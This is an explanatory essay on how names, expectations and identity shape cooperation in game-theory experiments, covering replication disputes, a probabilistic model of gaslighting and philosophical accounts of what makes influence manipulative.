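A name might also change the question people ask themselves. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen argued that people often decide what to do by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what a person like that does in that situation, rather than by comparing consequences. In the Community Game, Anna may think of herself as a neighbour and ask what a good neighbour would do. In the Wall Street Game, she may think of herself as a trader, and a trader does nothing wrong by taking the 5. These roles come with the situation, so she can switch between them without changing her idea of who she is.

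### When a change of expectations is enough

In Anna and Ben's original game, a name that changed only Anna's expectations would not change what she should do. It can in the version where both would feel guilty about defecting on someone who cooperates. If p is Anna's estimate of the chance that Ben will cooperate, cooperating is worth 3p to her and defecting is worth 1 + p, so she should cooperate if p is above one half. Suppose she puts p at 45 percent when their boss calls the work a "deal", and at 55 percent when he calls it a "joint project". With "deal", cooperating is worth 1.35 to her and defecting 1.45, so she defects. With "joint project", cooperating is worth 1.65 and defecting 1.55, so she cooperates, even though every outcome is worth the same to her as before.

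The boss could also change p by describing Ben's role. Suppose Anna thinks Ben is either a partner, who would cooperate 80 percent of the time, or an opportunist, who would cooperate 10 percent of the time. If r is the probability she gives to his being a partner, then p = 0.8r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.7r. She cooperates if r is above 4/7, or about 57 percent.

If Ben hears the same name and reasons the same way, each cooperates because they expect the other to, and both are right. If a different name had led them both to defect, expecting defection would have been just as correct. But if only Anna hears the friendly name, she may cooperate while Ben defects, and get 0.

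### Letting one player move first

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, tested whether a game's name changes what players want or what they expect of others. In their first experiment, 448 economics students in Stockholm played a prisoner's dilemma once. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 kronor (about seven dollars at the time), and if both defected, each earned 20. If only one defected, that player earned 80 and the other earned 5.

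When both players made their own choices, 26 percent cooperated in the Stock Market Game and 45 percent in the Community Game. This difference could arise without any change in what the students wanted. Suppose 26 percent would always cooperate, and another 19 percent would feel guilt worth 50 kronor if they defected on someone who cooperated. If p is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 50p + 5(1 − p) to this second group, and defecting is worth 30p + 20(1 − p) after subtracting the guilt. They should therefore cooperate if p is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. If the Stock Market name makes them expect 26 percent of people to cooperate, they defect, and if the Community name makes them expect 45 percent, they cooperate. In both games, the share who cooperate then matches what they expected.

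To test whether expectations were responsible, Ellingsen and colleagues ran another experiment with 272 students in which one player moved first. Suppose Anna moves first in the version with guilt. If she cooperates, Ben cooperates too, because he gets 3 instead of 2. If she defects, he defects, because he gets 1 instead of 0. He doesn't need to guess her move, and she can predict that he will copy it, so she cooperates. If the game's name matters only because it helps people guess what others will do, it should have no effect here. If it changes how guilty Ben would feel, he should be more willing to return Anna's cooperation in the Community Game.

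The name had no significant effect on either player. Second movers stated in advance how they would respond to each possible move, and they were almost equally willing to return cooperation under either name. This supports the explanation based on expectations.

The test was not very sensitive, however. Its participants came from the Stockholm School of Economics, where the name had changed cooperation by only 14 percentage points in the first experiment, from 21 to 35 percent. If the 272 students were evenly divided, there were 68 second movers for each name, and a study of that size would fail to detect a 14-point difference about half the time. Ellingsen and colleagues also point out that the experiments took place in different years. The second was in 2009, after the financial crisis, and public criticism of greedy bankers may have made students less willing to behave selfishly in a game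 named after the stock market.

In *Do People Care about Social Context?*, Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) studied a game in which only one person makes a decision, so nobody has to guess what anyone else will do. They found that names made no difference.

### When a computer chooses for the other person

In the first Stockholm experiment, a computer made the choice for some students' partners. It picked cooperation as often as real players did in the game with the same name. About 27 percent of these students cooperated in the Stock Market Game and 29 percent in the Community Game, so the effect of the name almost disappeared.

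Ellingsen and colleagues first thought that students had cooperated in the Community Game to look good to the other player. In a further experiment with 137 decision-makers, they let the passive person see the game and the choice. The game's name still had no effect, so a wish to look good probably doesn't explain the cooperation.

This is also a problem for the simplest account based on expectations. If students cared only about how likely the other side was to cooperate, it should not have mattered whether a person or a computer was choosing. But perhaps they expected the computer to cooperate less often than people did, since nobody told them the actual rates.

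Ellingsen and colleagues prefer another explanation, that some people are kind only to those they believe are also kind. For example, a student might value a kind person's money as much as her own, unless she is the worse off of the two. If she expects other kind people to cooperate in the Community Game and selfish people to defect, she should cooperate when she thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that the other player is kind. If a computer chooses for the other player, and is equally likely to cooperate whether that player is kind or selfish, she needs the chance of cooperation to be above 80 percent, because her cooperation might now benefit a selfish person and her defection might hurt a kind one.

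On this account, a name changes what people believe about each other's character as well as behaviour. People may also believe the name makes others kinder. If everyone believes this, cooperation can increase even if the name makes nobody kinder.

### Asking "what should we do?"

Team reasoning means asking "what should we do?" and doing one's part, instead of asking "what should I do?" Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, who developed theories of it, were interested in games that are surprisingly hard to solve by asking "what should I do?" For example, suppose Anna and Ben must each choose High or Low without talking. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently.

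If Anna asks what she should do, the answer depends on what she expects Ben to do, even though High seems the obvious choice. She should choose High if she thinks the probability that he will is above one third. His choice depends in turn on what he expects of her, and if each expects the other to choose Low, both are right to choose Low. Being kinder wouldn't help, because if each valued the other's payoff as much as their own, the payoffs of 2 and 1 would become 4 and 2, and they would face the same problem. But if they ask what they should do together, the answer is that both should choose High.

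In the prisoner's dilemma, Anna and Ben's combined payoff is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so the best plan for the pair is for both to cooperate. In Bacharach's version of the theory, someone who reasons as a team member does her part regardless of what she expects of the other, while in Sugden's she does it only if she expects the other to do the same. The combined payoff doesn't show how much each person gets. If Anna cooperates and Ben defects, their combined payoff is higher than if both had defected, but Anna gets nothing.

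Team reasoning could explain why some pilots expected cooperation but still defected in the Bursa Game. They may have asked what was best for them individually, while those in the Kommuna Game asked what was best for the pair. The Stockholm results count against this explanation. If it were right, second movers should have been more willing to return cooperation in the Community Game, but the name had no significant effect on them. Thinking about the other player cooperating might have led second movers to think as a team whatever the game was called, but this would not explain why the name also had no significant effect on first movers, who had no such prompt.

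### Which ideas come to mind?

Bacharach also developed variable frame theory, which deals with the concepts people use to describe their choices. *What situation is this?* (Gibbons, LiCalzi and Warglien, 2017) quotes his definition of a frame as "the set of concepts an agent uses in thinking about the world". People can only choose an option they can describe to themselves.

Suppose two people see the same 20 wooden blocks in different orders, and win a prize if they pick the same one. Two blocks are red and 18 are yellow, and one of the yellow blocks has an unusual grain. If neither person notices any differences, they can only pick at random, and they will match one time in 20. If both notice the colours, they can each pick a red block, and they will match half the time. Someone who also notices the grain has a third option, picking the unusual block.

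Whether to pick the unusual block depends on how many others notice the grain. Let v be the proportion who do, and suppose everyone notices the colours. If all those who notice the grain pick the unusual block, each wins with probability v. If they pick a red block like everyone else, each wins with probability one half. The unusual block is therefore the better choice for them if v is above one half. Someone who says "look at the grain" to both players raises v to 1 without telling them what to choose, and they can then win every time.

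Bacharach applied the same idea to "we", a concept that also may or may not come to mind. A name like "Community Game" may make people more likely to think of it. A message can also influence whom the word includes. If Anna thinks of herself and Ben as "we", team reasoning leads her to cooperate. If a relative reminds her that the family needs her at home, she may think of the family as "we" and, still reasoning as a team member, leave Ben with the work for their sake.

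### Treating different interactions as the same

People also rely on concepts to recognise what kind of interaction they are in, and may treat quite different games as the same situation. Gibbons and colleagues show that this can make people cooperate more or less than they would if they told the games apart.

In the first row below, Anna and Ben have common interests and both do best by cooperating. In the second, one can gain only at the other's expense, so both defect. The third row is their original prisoner's dilemma. The last two rows show average payoffs for people who can't tell apart two equally common games.

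| Anna's payoffs | Both cooperate | Only Anna cooperates | Only Anna defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common interests | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Contest | 0 | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Common interests or contest | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Common interests or prisoner's dilemma | 6.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Players who confuse common-interest games with contests see a prisoner's dilemma and always defect, which gives them 1 each on average. Gibbons and colleagues call this a fog of conflict. If the players could tell the two games apart, they would get 10 in common-interest games and 0 in contests, for an average of 5. In a fog of cooperation, players confuse common-interest games with prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperating is then always better, and they average 6.5. Telling these games apart would reduce their average to 5.5, because they would defect in every prisoner's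 dilemma.

Gibbons and colleagues then consider a range of interactions, each of which may turn out to be a matter of common interests or a contest. The interactions differ in how likely common interests are and how large the gains from cooperating are compared with what one player could take from the other. Both are numbers between 0 and 1, and cooperating is best if they add up to more than 1. But players only notice whether each number is high or low. They cooperate if both are high and defect if both are low. If one is high and the other low, they do whatever is better on average in such situations, which depends on where they draw the line between high and low.

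The table shows the average payoff when both people use the same cutoff for both numbers. People who could tell all the interactions apart would get 0.33.

| Where they draw the line | What they do if one number is high and one low | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Defect | 0.42 |
| 0.45 | Defect | 0.14 |
| 0.55 | Cooperate | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | Cooperate | −0.16 |

A pair that draws the line at 0.45 and a pair that draws it at 0.55 classify about four fifths of interactions identically, but the second pair earns three times as much. If the first pair visited the second to learn from them, the visitors would see their hosts cooperate in what looked like prisoner's dilemmas, and would not understand why.

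A leader can try to move the line people draw between low and high by telling stories or praising certain behaviour, but this can lower people's payoffs. Suppose people draw the line at 0.5 for the likelihood of common interests and at 0.6 for the gains from cooperating. Their average payoff is 0.41. If a leader gets them to lower the line for gains to 0.51, their payoff rises to 0.43. If the line drops slightly further, to 0.49, their payoff falls to 0.07. Situations where one value is high and the other is low now include too many weak cases, so people stop cooperating in all of them, which is about half of all interactions.

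A successful change can also look like a failure at first. If the second line moves from 0.40 to 0.55, people should eventually start cooperating in these mixed situations, and their average payoff should rise from 0.13 to 0.42. But if they stick to their old habits for a while, the payoff first falls to 0.02, and the leader may give up too early.

These results are purely theoretical and depend on both people drawing their lines in the same places and knowing the average payoffs. Gibbons and colleagues suggest that two people whose lines differ slightly may get along for some time before something unexpected happens. Anna might then see a betrayal in what Ben had considered an ordinary contest.

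## How can a message change a person's view of themselves?

A sentence like "You've never been a person who walks away" describes what Anna is like in general, so it can influence her in many situations. In the Community Game, by contrast, she could act like a neighbour for an hour and then think of herself exactly as she did before. A message can also change how much she trusts her own eyes and memory, which then affects how she responds to everything else people tell her.

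### Identity as part of the payoff

In *Economics and Identity*, Akerlof and Kranton (2000) added a person's sense of self to the payoffs of economic theory. In their model, people belong to social categories, such as "man" or "woman", and each category has rules for how its members should behave. People feel confirmed in who they are when they follow these rules and anxious or uncomfortable when they break them.

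Suppose a friend convinces Anna that she is a reliable person and that reliable people always do their share. If breaking this rule lowers her payoff by 3, defecting gives her 2 instead of 5 when Ben cooperates, and −2 instead of 1 when he defects. Cooperating still gives her 3 if he cooperates and 0 if he defects, so it is now better for her either way.

Guilt about letting Ben down could change her choice only if she trusted him enough. If he appeals to her identity instead, she will do her share even if she expects him to do nothing, and he can take the 5.

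Identity also gives people a reason to police one another. In Akerlof and Kranton's model, one member's behaviour can threaten another member's sense of who he is. Suppose parental leave is worth 4 to a new father, but he would lose 2 because he thinks real men don't take it. He would still take it, for a net gain of 2. A colleague with the same idea of manhood would lose 3 by watching him do so, and could recover this by mocking him. Mocking him would leave the colleague 1 worse off and the father 3 worse off. The father expects this, so taking leave is worth 4 − 2 − 3 = −1 to him and he stays at work. Someone who persuaded both men that looking after a baby is manly would remove the father's initial loss and the colleague's reason to mock him, without changing how much either cares about being a man.

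### Acts as evidence about oneself

Anna might not know whether she is reliable. In the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's theory of self-signalling, people like Anna treat their own actions as evidence of their character. The theory assumes that people remember what they did better than why they did it. People may want a good opinion of themselves because it is pleasant or because it helps them. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a non-smoker finds it easier to refuse a cigarette.

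Suppose Anna thinks she is equally likely to be loyal or disloyal, and that loyal people do their share 90 percent of the time and disloyal people 30 percent. If she does her share, Bayes's rule raises her belief that she is loyal to 75 percent (0.45 out of 0.60). If she doesn't, it falls to 12.5 percent (0.05 out of 0.40). If being certain of her loyalty is worth 4 more to her than being certain of her disloyalty, this difference of 62.5 percentage points is worth 2.5, which is more than the 2 she would gain by leaving the work to Ben when he cooperates.

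The effect depends on how sure she already is of her loyalty. If she starts out 95 percent sure, she will end up 98 percent sure if she does her share and 73 percent sure if she doesn't. The difference is now worth only 1 to her, so she leaves the work to Ben. A friend who wants her to do her share may therefore do better to say "I'm starting to wonder about you" than "I know how loyal you are". Psychologists call it moral licensing when people behave worse because they already feel good about themselves. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) covers this effect in its survey of research on self-image.

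The survey also covers excuses, which make an act weaker evidence of what a person is like. Suppose Ben's rival tells Anna that nobody could expect her to work with such a bad headache, and she comes to believe that even loyal people with headaches do their share only 40 percent of the time. Starting again from even odds, she will be 57 percent confident that she is loyal if she works and 46 percent confident if she doesn't, so protecting her self-image is now worth less than half a point.

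These percentages would have to change if everyone reasoned like Anna. Disloyal people would also do their share in order to feel loyal, so doing one's share would be weaker evidence of loyalty.

### "Voting" or "being a voter"

In *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self*, Bryan, Walton and colleagues (2011) tested whether a small change of wording could use this motive. Before an election, people answered ten survey questions about voting. Half were asked questions that used a verb, such as how important it was to them "to vote", and the rest were asked questions that used a noun, such as how important it was to them "to be a voter". The noun was meant to make people see voting as a chance to become, or remain, a certain kind of person.

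Official records later showed who had voted. In California in 2008, turnout was 95.5 percent among people who had read the noun and 81.8 percent among those who had read the verb. That experiment had only 88 participants, so if the groups were equal in size, the difference was six voters. In a second experiment in New Jersey, with 214 participants, the difference was 11 percentage points.

These effects are remarkably large. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior*, point out that a phone call from a live volunteer typically raises turnout by about 3 points, and a piece of non-partisan mail by half a point. They repeated the experiment by telephone before the 2014 primary elections in three states. The noun led people to give more positive answers in the survey, so they seem to have noticed the wording, but turnout was 1 point lower with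 the noun.

Three of the original researchers replied that few people care about being a voter in a dull primary. Nearly half of these primaries were uncontested. But in the original experiments, the effect was about the same size in New Jersey's election for governor, where 47 percent of registered voters took part, and in the presidential election in California, where 79 percent did. If an election's prominence mattered so much, we would expect a larger effect in the presidential election.

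The table shows all five experiments that measured turnout.

| Election | People compared | Turnout with verb | Difference with noun (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, California, 2008 | 88 | 82% | +14 |
| Governor, New Jersey, 2009 | 214 | 79% | +11 |
| Primaries, three states, 2014 | 4,468 | 31% | −1 |
| Three governors and a mayor, 2015 | 3,078 | 44% | −2 |
| President, seven states, 2016 | 1,678 | 79% | −3 |

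Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) reanalysed the data and disputed the fourth result in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*. They objected that the published analysis adjusted for far too many variables and included people who took the survey on election day, when many had probably already voted. They ran 270 versions of the analysis that they considered reasonable, and half showed a statistically significant benefit from the noun. The median effect was 3.6 points. When they shuffled the data so that only chance could produce an effect, a median this large appeared 1.5 percent of the time.

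This seriously challenges the claim that the 2015 experiment found no effect. But Bryan and his co-authors chose their 270 versions after the data were public, and they say they are not impartial. Even their estimate is only about a third the size of the smaller original effect.

The fifth experiment was a better test because the researchers registered their design and analysis in advance. Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, surveyed people online the day before the 2016 presidential election, which attracted a lot of interest. Turnout was 75.9 percent with the noun, 78.5 percent with the verb, and 77.8 percent among people who answered questions about shopping. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference (noun minus verb), calculated from these results, runs from about −6.6 to +1.4 points. This excludes both the original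 effects and the 3.6 points from the reanalysis. The three most competitive states had too few participants to rule out an effect of 3.6 points there.

So there is little reason to believe that the noun gets more people to vote. The theory of self-signalling could still be true, because swapping a verb for a noun may not change how people see themselves.

### Bankers who think about their jobs

People have many identities, and a message can bring one of them to mind without telling them anything new. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested this with 128 employees of a large international bank. Half answered questions about their work, and the other half answered unrelated questions. All of them then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results. Each winning toss was worth about $20.

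Nobody could tell whether any one person had lied, but honest reports of the coin tosses should average about 50 percent wins. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, bank employees who had not been thinking about work reported winning 51.6 percent of their tosses, and those who had been reported 58.2 percent. If the coins were fair, the second group reported about one in six losing tosses as wins. Cohn and his colleagues blamed the culture of banking, since bank employees seemed more or less honest when they were not thinking about their jobs. People in other professions did not become more dishonest when they thought about their jobs.

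In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) tried to reproduce this with 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 of a bank in Asia. Thinking about work did not make either group significantly more dishonest. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, but only two agreed to take part, both commercial banks. The original team replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let researchers in.

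They may be right, and both sets of results can be correct if banks have different cultures. But anyone can explain a failed replication this way after the fact. A convincing test would measure how each bank's employees think a banker should behave and use that to predict who will cheat. Until somebody does this, the original finding is a plausible result from one bank and tells us little about bankers in general.

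In one version of a tax experiment in Guatemala, people had to describe themselves as either "an honest taxpayer who declares truthfully" or "a busy taxpayer who declares quickly". *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention* reports that the experiment's honesty prompts had no effect. Brief reminders of identity from a stranger therefore seem to be a weak and unreliable way to change behaviour. These experiments provide much less evidence about how a parent or partner can change a person's self-image over several years.

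### Gaslighting

In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, Gregory wants his wife, Paula, to believe she is losing her mind. He hides things and tells her she has lost them. At night he secretly searches the attic for jewels, and turning on the gas lamps there dims the lights in the rest of the house. He lets her think she is imagining the dimming.

In her influential paper *Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting* (2014), the philosopher Kate Abramson argues that a gaslighter tries to make someone feel that her perceptions, memories or reactions are so groundless that she must be crazy. He may not realise he is doing this. He can't bear her disagreement, and wants to leave her unable to disagree with him at all. He needs her to agree that something is wrong with her, whereas a merely dismissive husband doesn't care what his wife thinks as long as she leaves him alone.

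In *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argues that gaslighting makes the victim choose between rejecting what someone tells her and doubting her own basic competence in some area, and that it doesn't require any particular motive. When Gregory tells Paula in the film *Gaslight* that the lights have not dimmed, she has to conclude either that he is wrong about something obvious or that she can't trust her eyes.

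The two accounts disagree about a doctor who sincerely but wrongly tells a patient that she is imagining her pain. If he would be happy for her to get a second opinion, he doesn't have the motive Abramson describes. On Kirk-Giannini's account he could still be gaslighting her, because she has to doubt either him or her own ability to tell when she is in pain. This account has the advantage that a patient can recognise her predicament without knowing what the doctor wants. But a daughter who gently tells her father that his memory is failing also forces him to choose between doubting her and doubting himself. An account that leaves out motives therefore needs another way to distinguish her from a gaslighter, such as whether the father's memory really is failing.

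### What losing self-trust does to a person's beliefs

Suppose that, before looking, Paula thinks the lights are as likely to have dimmed as not. She looks, and they seem to have dimmed. Gregory says they haven't. She thinks her own observations are right 90 percent of the time and his statements are right 60 percent of the time, and she assumes their mistakes are independent.

If the lights dimmed, the probability that she is right and he is wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If they didn't, the probability that she is wrong and he is right is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Her confidence that they dimmed should therefore be 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86 percent.

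Now suppose Gregory has persuaded her that she is right only 55 percent of the time. The two probabilities become 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 and 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, and her confidence falls to 0.22 ÷ 0.49, or about 45 percent. She now thinks it more likely that the lights didn't dim, although she trusts him no more than before. To lower her confidence this much by improving his own reputation instead, he would have had to convince her that he was right about 92 percent of the time.

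Gregory's word alone would not be enough to convince Paula that her memory is bad, because she considers him right only 60 percent of the time. If she starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that her memory is right 55 percent of the time instead of 90, hearing him say so should raise that chance only to about 7 percent. But he can also stage evidence by secretly taking things from her bag. Each time she is sure she put something in her bag and it isn't there, a bad memory becomes more likely, because such a mistake has a probability of 45 percent with a bad memory and only 10 percent with a good one. Three missing objects raise the probability of a bad memory from 5 to 83 percent. Paula reasons correctly, except that it doesn't occur to her that Gregory took the things.

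### Why it is hard to notice from the inside

Paula has to rely on the same eyes and memory that Gregory has taught her to doubt to discover what he is doing. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he is deceiving her, and then she sees him slip her brooch into his pocket. If she trusts her eyes to be right 90 percent of the time, her suspicion should rise to 50 percent. If she trusts them only 55 percent of the time, it should rise to just 12 percent. She would then need eleven such independent observations to become as suspicious as one would have made her before he taught her to doubt herself.

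Their disagreements also start to count against her. When she trusted herself at 90 percent, she would have thought he was wrong in about 17 out of 20 disagreements. At 55 percent, she thinks he was wrong in about 9 and she was wrong in the other 11. Each new disagreement now seems slightly more likely to be her mistake than his, so he can lower her trust in herself further just by continuing to contradict her.

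Another person's observations do not have this problem. In the film, a detective visits the house and sees the lights dim too. If Paula thinks his reports are right 90 percent of the time and he has no connection with Gregory, her confidence that the lights dimmed rises from 45 to 88 percent. A gaslighter therefore has good reason to keep his victim away from other people, or to persuade her that they also think she is mad.

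### When the criticism is right

People should sometimes trust themselves less. Suppose a doctor normally reads X-rays correctly 90 percent of the time, but only 55 percent of the time after thirty hours awake. If a colleague tells her this during such a shift, and she then disagrees about an X-ray with someone who is right 60 percent of the time, she should be 45 percent confident in her own reading. Without the warning, she would have been 86 percent confident and might well have harmed a patient.

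The numbers are the same as Paula's, so we can't tell from them which of the two women is being wronged. The colleague's criticism is true, and it has a specific cause and a limited scope. It gives the doctor no reason to doubt her memory of a conversation last week, or her reading of X-rays after a good night's sleep. She can also check it by reading ten old X-rays with known diagnoses, so she doesn't have to rely on her own impression or her colleague's word. Getting nine right is about 19 times as likely if her accuracy is still 90 percent as it is if her accuracy has dropped to 55 percent. An honest critic should welcome such a test, which Gregory would have to prevent or tamper with.

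True criticism can still leave someone with too little confidence. If Paula really did misplace one thing in ten, Gregory would not need to hide things to make her doubt her memory. He could point out each thing she lost and never mention the things she didn't lose. Unless she kept count herself, she might conclude that her memory was hopeless.

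## What makes an influence manipulative?

Gregory manipulates Paula, but the colleague who warns a tired doctor about her X-rays does not manipulate the doctor, although both lower a woman's trust in her own judgement by the same amount. Philosophers who try to explain the difference have to answer which influences are manipulation (the identification question) and when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). These terms are used by Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on manipulation and also defends his own theory of it.

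One could define manipulation as wrongful influence, just as murder is wrongful killing. Allen Wood and most other philosophers avoid this definition because calling an influence manipulative would then not explain why it was wrong. If someone asked what was wrong with the founder's pitch to the investor, "it was manipulative" would only repeat that it was wrong. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, also mention Wood's example of a politician whom many people would applaud for skilfully manipulating a heckler into silence instead of having security guards remove him.

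It is equally unhelpful to define manipulation as any influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Anyone who accepted this definition and thought manipulation was always wrong would have to conclude that people may influence one another only by argument.

### Does manipulation bypass reason?

A popular view is that manipulators bypass or subvert the other person's reasoning. This best fits hypnosis and subliminal advertising, if we imagine them to be as powerful as they are in films. A viewer who bought a drink because of a message too brief to notice would not have weighed any reasons for buying it. But hardly any everyday manipulation bypasses reasoning in this literal sense. People who give in to a guilt trip, for example, do think about what to do.

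A looser version counts every influence that doesn't work by giving reasons as manipulative, which includes too much. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) points out that people smile at clerks to get better service and dress smartly for job interviews, and we wouldn't normally call either manipulative. Asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour also works largely through feeling. We could count appropriate emotions as part of reason, but then we would need to know which emotional appeals are appropriate, which is nearly the question we started with.

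Reframing is an especially hard case for this view because it usually changes what people reason about without impairing their reasoning. The investor who accepted the founder's false story applied Bayes's rule to it correctly. The player who heard B's truthful disclosure followed her own rule for making decisions, and B relied on that.

Perhaps the founder and B subverted reasoning instead of bypassing it. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) examines several things this could mean. Suppose the purpose of reasoning is to help people achieve their aims, given what they already believe. In one of the paper's examples, Jacques is convinced that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence. After reflecting, Jacques accepts them and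 kills himself. James manipulated him, even though Jacques thought calmly and acted consistently with his beliefs.

We could say instead that the purpose of reasoning is to lead people to what they really have reason to do, whatever they currently believe. Jacques's reasoning then failed, because he was wrong to think that a world without God would give him a reason to die. Gorin responds with cases in which someone is manipulated into doing what they really have reason to do. Suppose someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments until then, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. You were right to follow his advice and did so for good reasons. Yet if you later found the plan in his diary, you could reasonably say that he had been manipulating you. Ben could treat Anna similarly by doing his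 share of a dozen small projects so that she will trust him with a large one.

Gorin concludes that people can manipulate with good reasons and sound arguments, because a manipulator cares whether a reason works, not whether it is good. This is a convincing objection to the view that manipulation always damages reasoning. The example of the planned lie is weaker evidence for the claim that manipulators need not mislead anyone, because the planner wants you to think he is honest when he isn't.

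### Hidden influence and open nagging

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in ways they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Gregory's scheme fits this definition well, because it would fail if Paula knew he was taking her things. The definition also explains why manipulation seems to threaten people's control over their own lives, since they can't examine an influence they haven't noticed.

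Manipulation does not seem to require hiding the influence or its purpose. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening for a month hides neither. Guilt trips can be just as open. Jongepier and Klenk observe that we can know someone is trying to make us feel guilty, and still feel guilty and act on it. They add that people complain about manipulative advertisements precisely when they notice what the advertiser is trying to do. If manipulation had to be hidden, these complaints would be mistaken.

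Defenders of the definition could classify open guilt trips as a mild form of coercion. They could also say that manipulators need only try to hide their influence, hide their intentions, or be able to deny them plausibly. None of these replies works well for the teenager, who makes no threats, has no secret aim and couldn't plausibly deny wanting the phone.

### Trickery and peer pressure

In 1996, Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make people fall short of the standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. By these standards, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Shakespeare's Iago is the standard example. He makes Othello believe false things about his wife and feel a jealousy that she has done nothing to deserve.

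This approach improves on the idea of bypassing reason because it can distinguish emotional appeals that manipulate from those that don't. A friend who makes Anna feel guilty about abandoning Ben may be helping her see her decision as it is, while a friend who makes her feel equally guilty about taking one day of sick leave is distorting it.

Other philosophers have proposed variations. Claudia Mills thinks manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Anne Barnhill adds that the resulting beliefs, desires or emotions are typically not in the person's interest. They also disagree about whose standards determine whether a reason or belief is faulty. Noggle and Mills use the manipulator's standards, so a founder who had come to believe his false story would not be manipulating the investor. Jason Hanna prefers objective standards, by which even a sincere founder could be introducing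 a faulty belief.

Peer pressure is the main counterexample. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Taylor, who needs a cheap place to stay in an expensive city and ends up in a fraternity house with a heavy drinking culture. He hates drinking but feels he must join in to keep his place. In Klenk's view, if Taylor is right about this, the others have manipulated him without trying to give him any false belief or unsuitable emotion.

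Cohen argues that trickery isn't enough for manipulation either. In his example, a passer-by asks a grumpy man whether a street leads to the market. The man knows the answer but says he has no idea, to avoid talking. He gives the passer-by a false belief, but Cohen doesn't count this as manipulation because the man hasn't tried to understand the passer-by or use him for anything.

### Pressure, and whether giving in is a mistake

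In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early account of manipulation as pressure. They imagine a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but feels intimidated and agrees for the sake of their relationship. Refusing would have been awkward but possible. On this view, manipulation puts more pressure on a person than giving reasons does, but less than coercion does.

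This covers nagging and peer pressure, but the founder put no pressure on the investor. The amount of pressure also doesn't reliably separate manipulation from coercion. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you give him your shoes with a rich man who likes to toy with people and offers you a million dollars for your shoes. You might well find the money harder to resist, but only the gang member coerces you.

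In an early version of his definition in 1978, Joel Rudinow described manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This leaves it unclear why we use one word for both. Noggle suggests in his Mistake Account, the subject of a 2025 book, that both work by getting people to make mistakes. Trickery produces mistaken beliefs or emotions, and manipulative pressure makes people act akratically, or against their own better judgement.

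Suppose a parent thinks a phone would do their teenager 5 points of harm, while another month of the teenager's nagging would do the family 2 points of harm. By the parent's own standards, giving in is a mistake. But if the nagging would do 8 points of harm, giving in would be the right decision. The teenager behaves the same way in both cases, so it would be odd to count only the first as manipulation.

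Cohen makes this objection with a different example. A couple are discussing a camping trip that one of them doesn't want to go on. The other calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. The reluctant parent knows exactly what her partner has done, and she gives in because she correctly judges that it is now better to go than to disappoint the children. Her partner still seems to have manipulated her, even though she has made no mistake.

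In game-theoretic terms, her partner has changed her payoffs. Suppose the trip was worth −2 to her and staying at home was worth 0. If the prospect of disappointing the children lowers the value of staying at home to −5, the trip becomes the better choice. Noggle could reply that her partner manipulated the situation and not her. His 1996 theory covered only direct influence on a person, and Mills also reserves the word "manipulation" for direct influence. But the distinction is hard to apply. A threat to end a friendship also changes the other person's situation, yet Noggle says in his encyclopedia article that it interferes with a person's psychology at least as directly as Iago's planting of a handkerchief for Othello to find.

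### What manipulators care about

Klenk thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to what manipulators try to do and too little to what they fail to do. He defines manipulation as negligent influence, meaning that manipulators use whatever method works without caring whether it helps the other person see reasons. People who want to persuade would choose another method if theirs didn't reveal any reasons.

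This covers the fraternity, the founder, and a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it. It also covers people who manipulate without a plan, such as someone who sulks until he gets his way without realising what he is doing. Klenk compares manipulation to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, which is speech by people who don't care whether what they say is true.

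The definition is very broad. Someone who puts an arm around a distressed friend probably isn't choosing the gesture for its power to reveal reasons, so the definition may count it as manipulation. Klenk accepts that lovers, parents and friends often manipulate one another, but says this need not be wrong.

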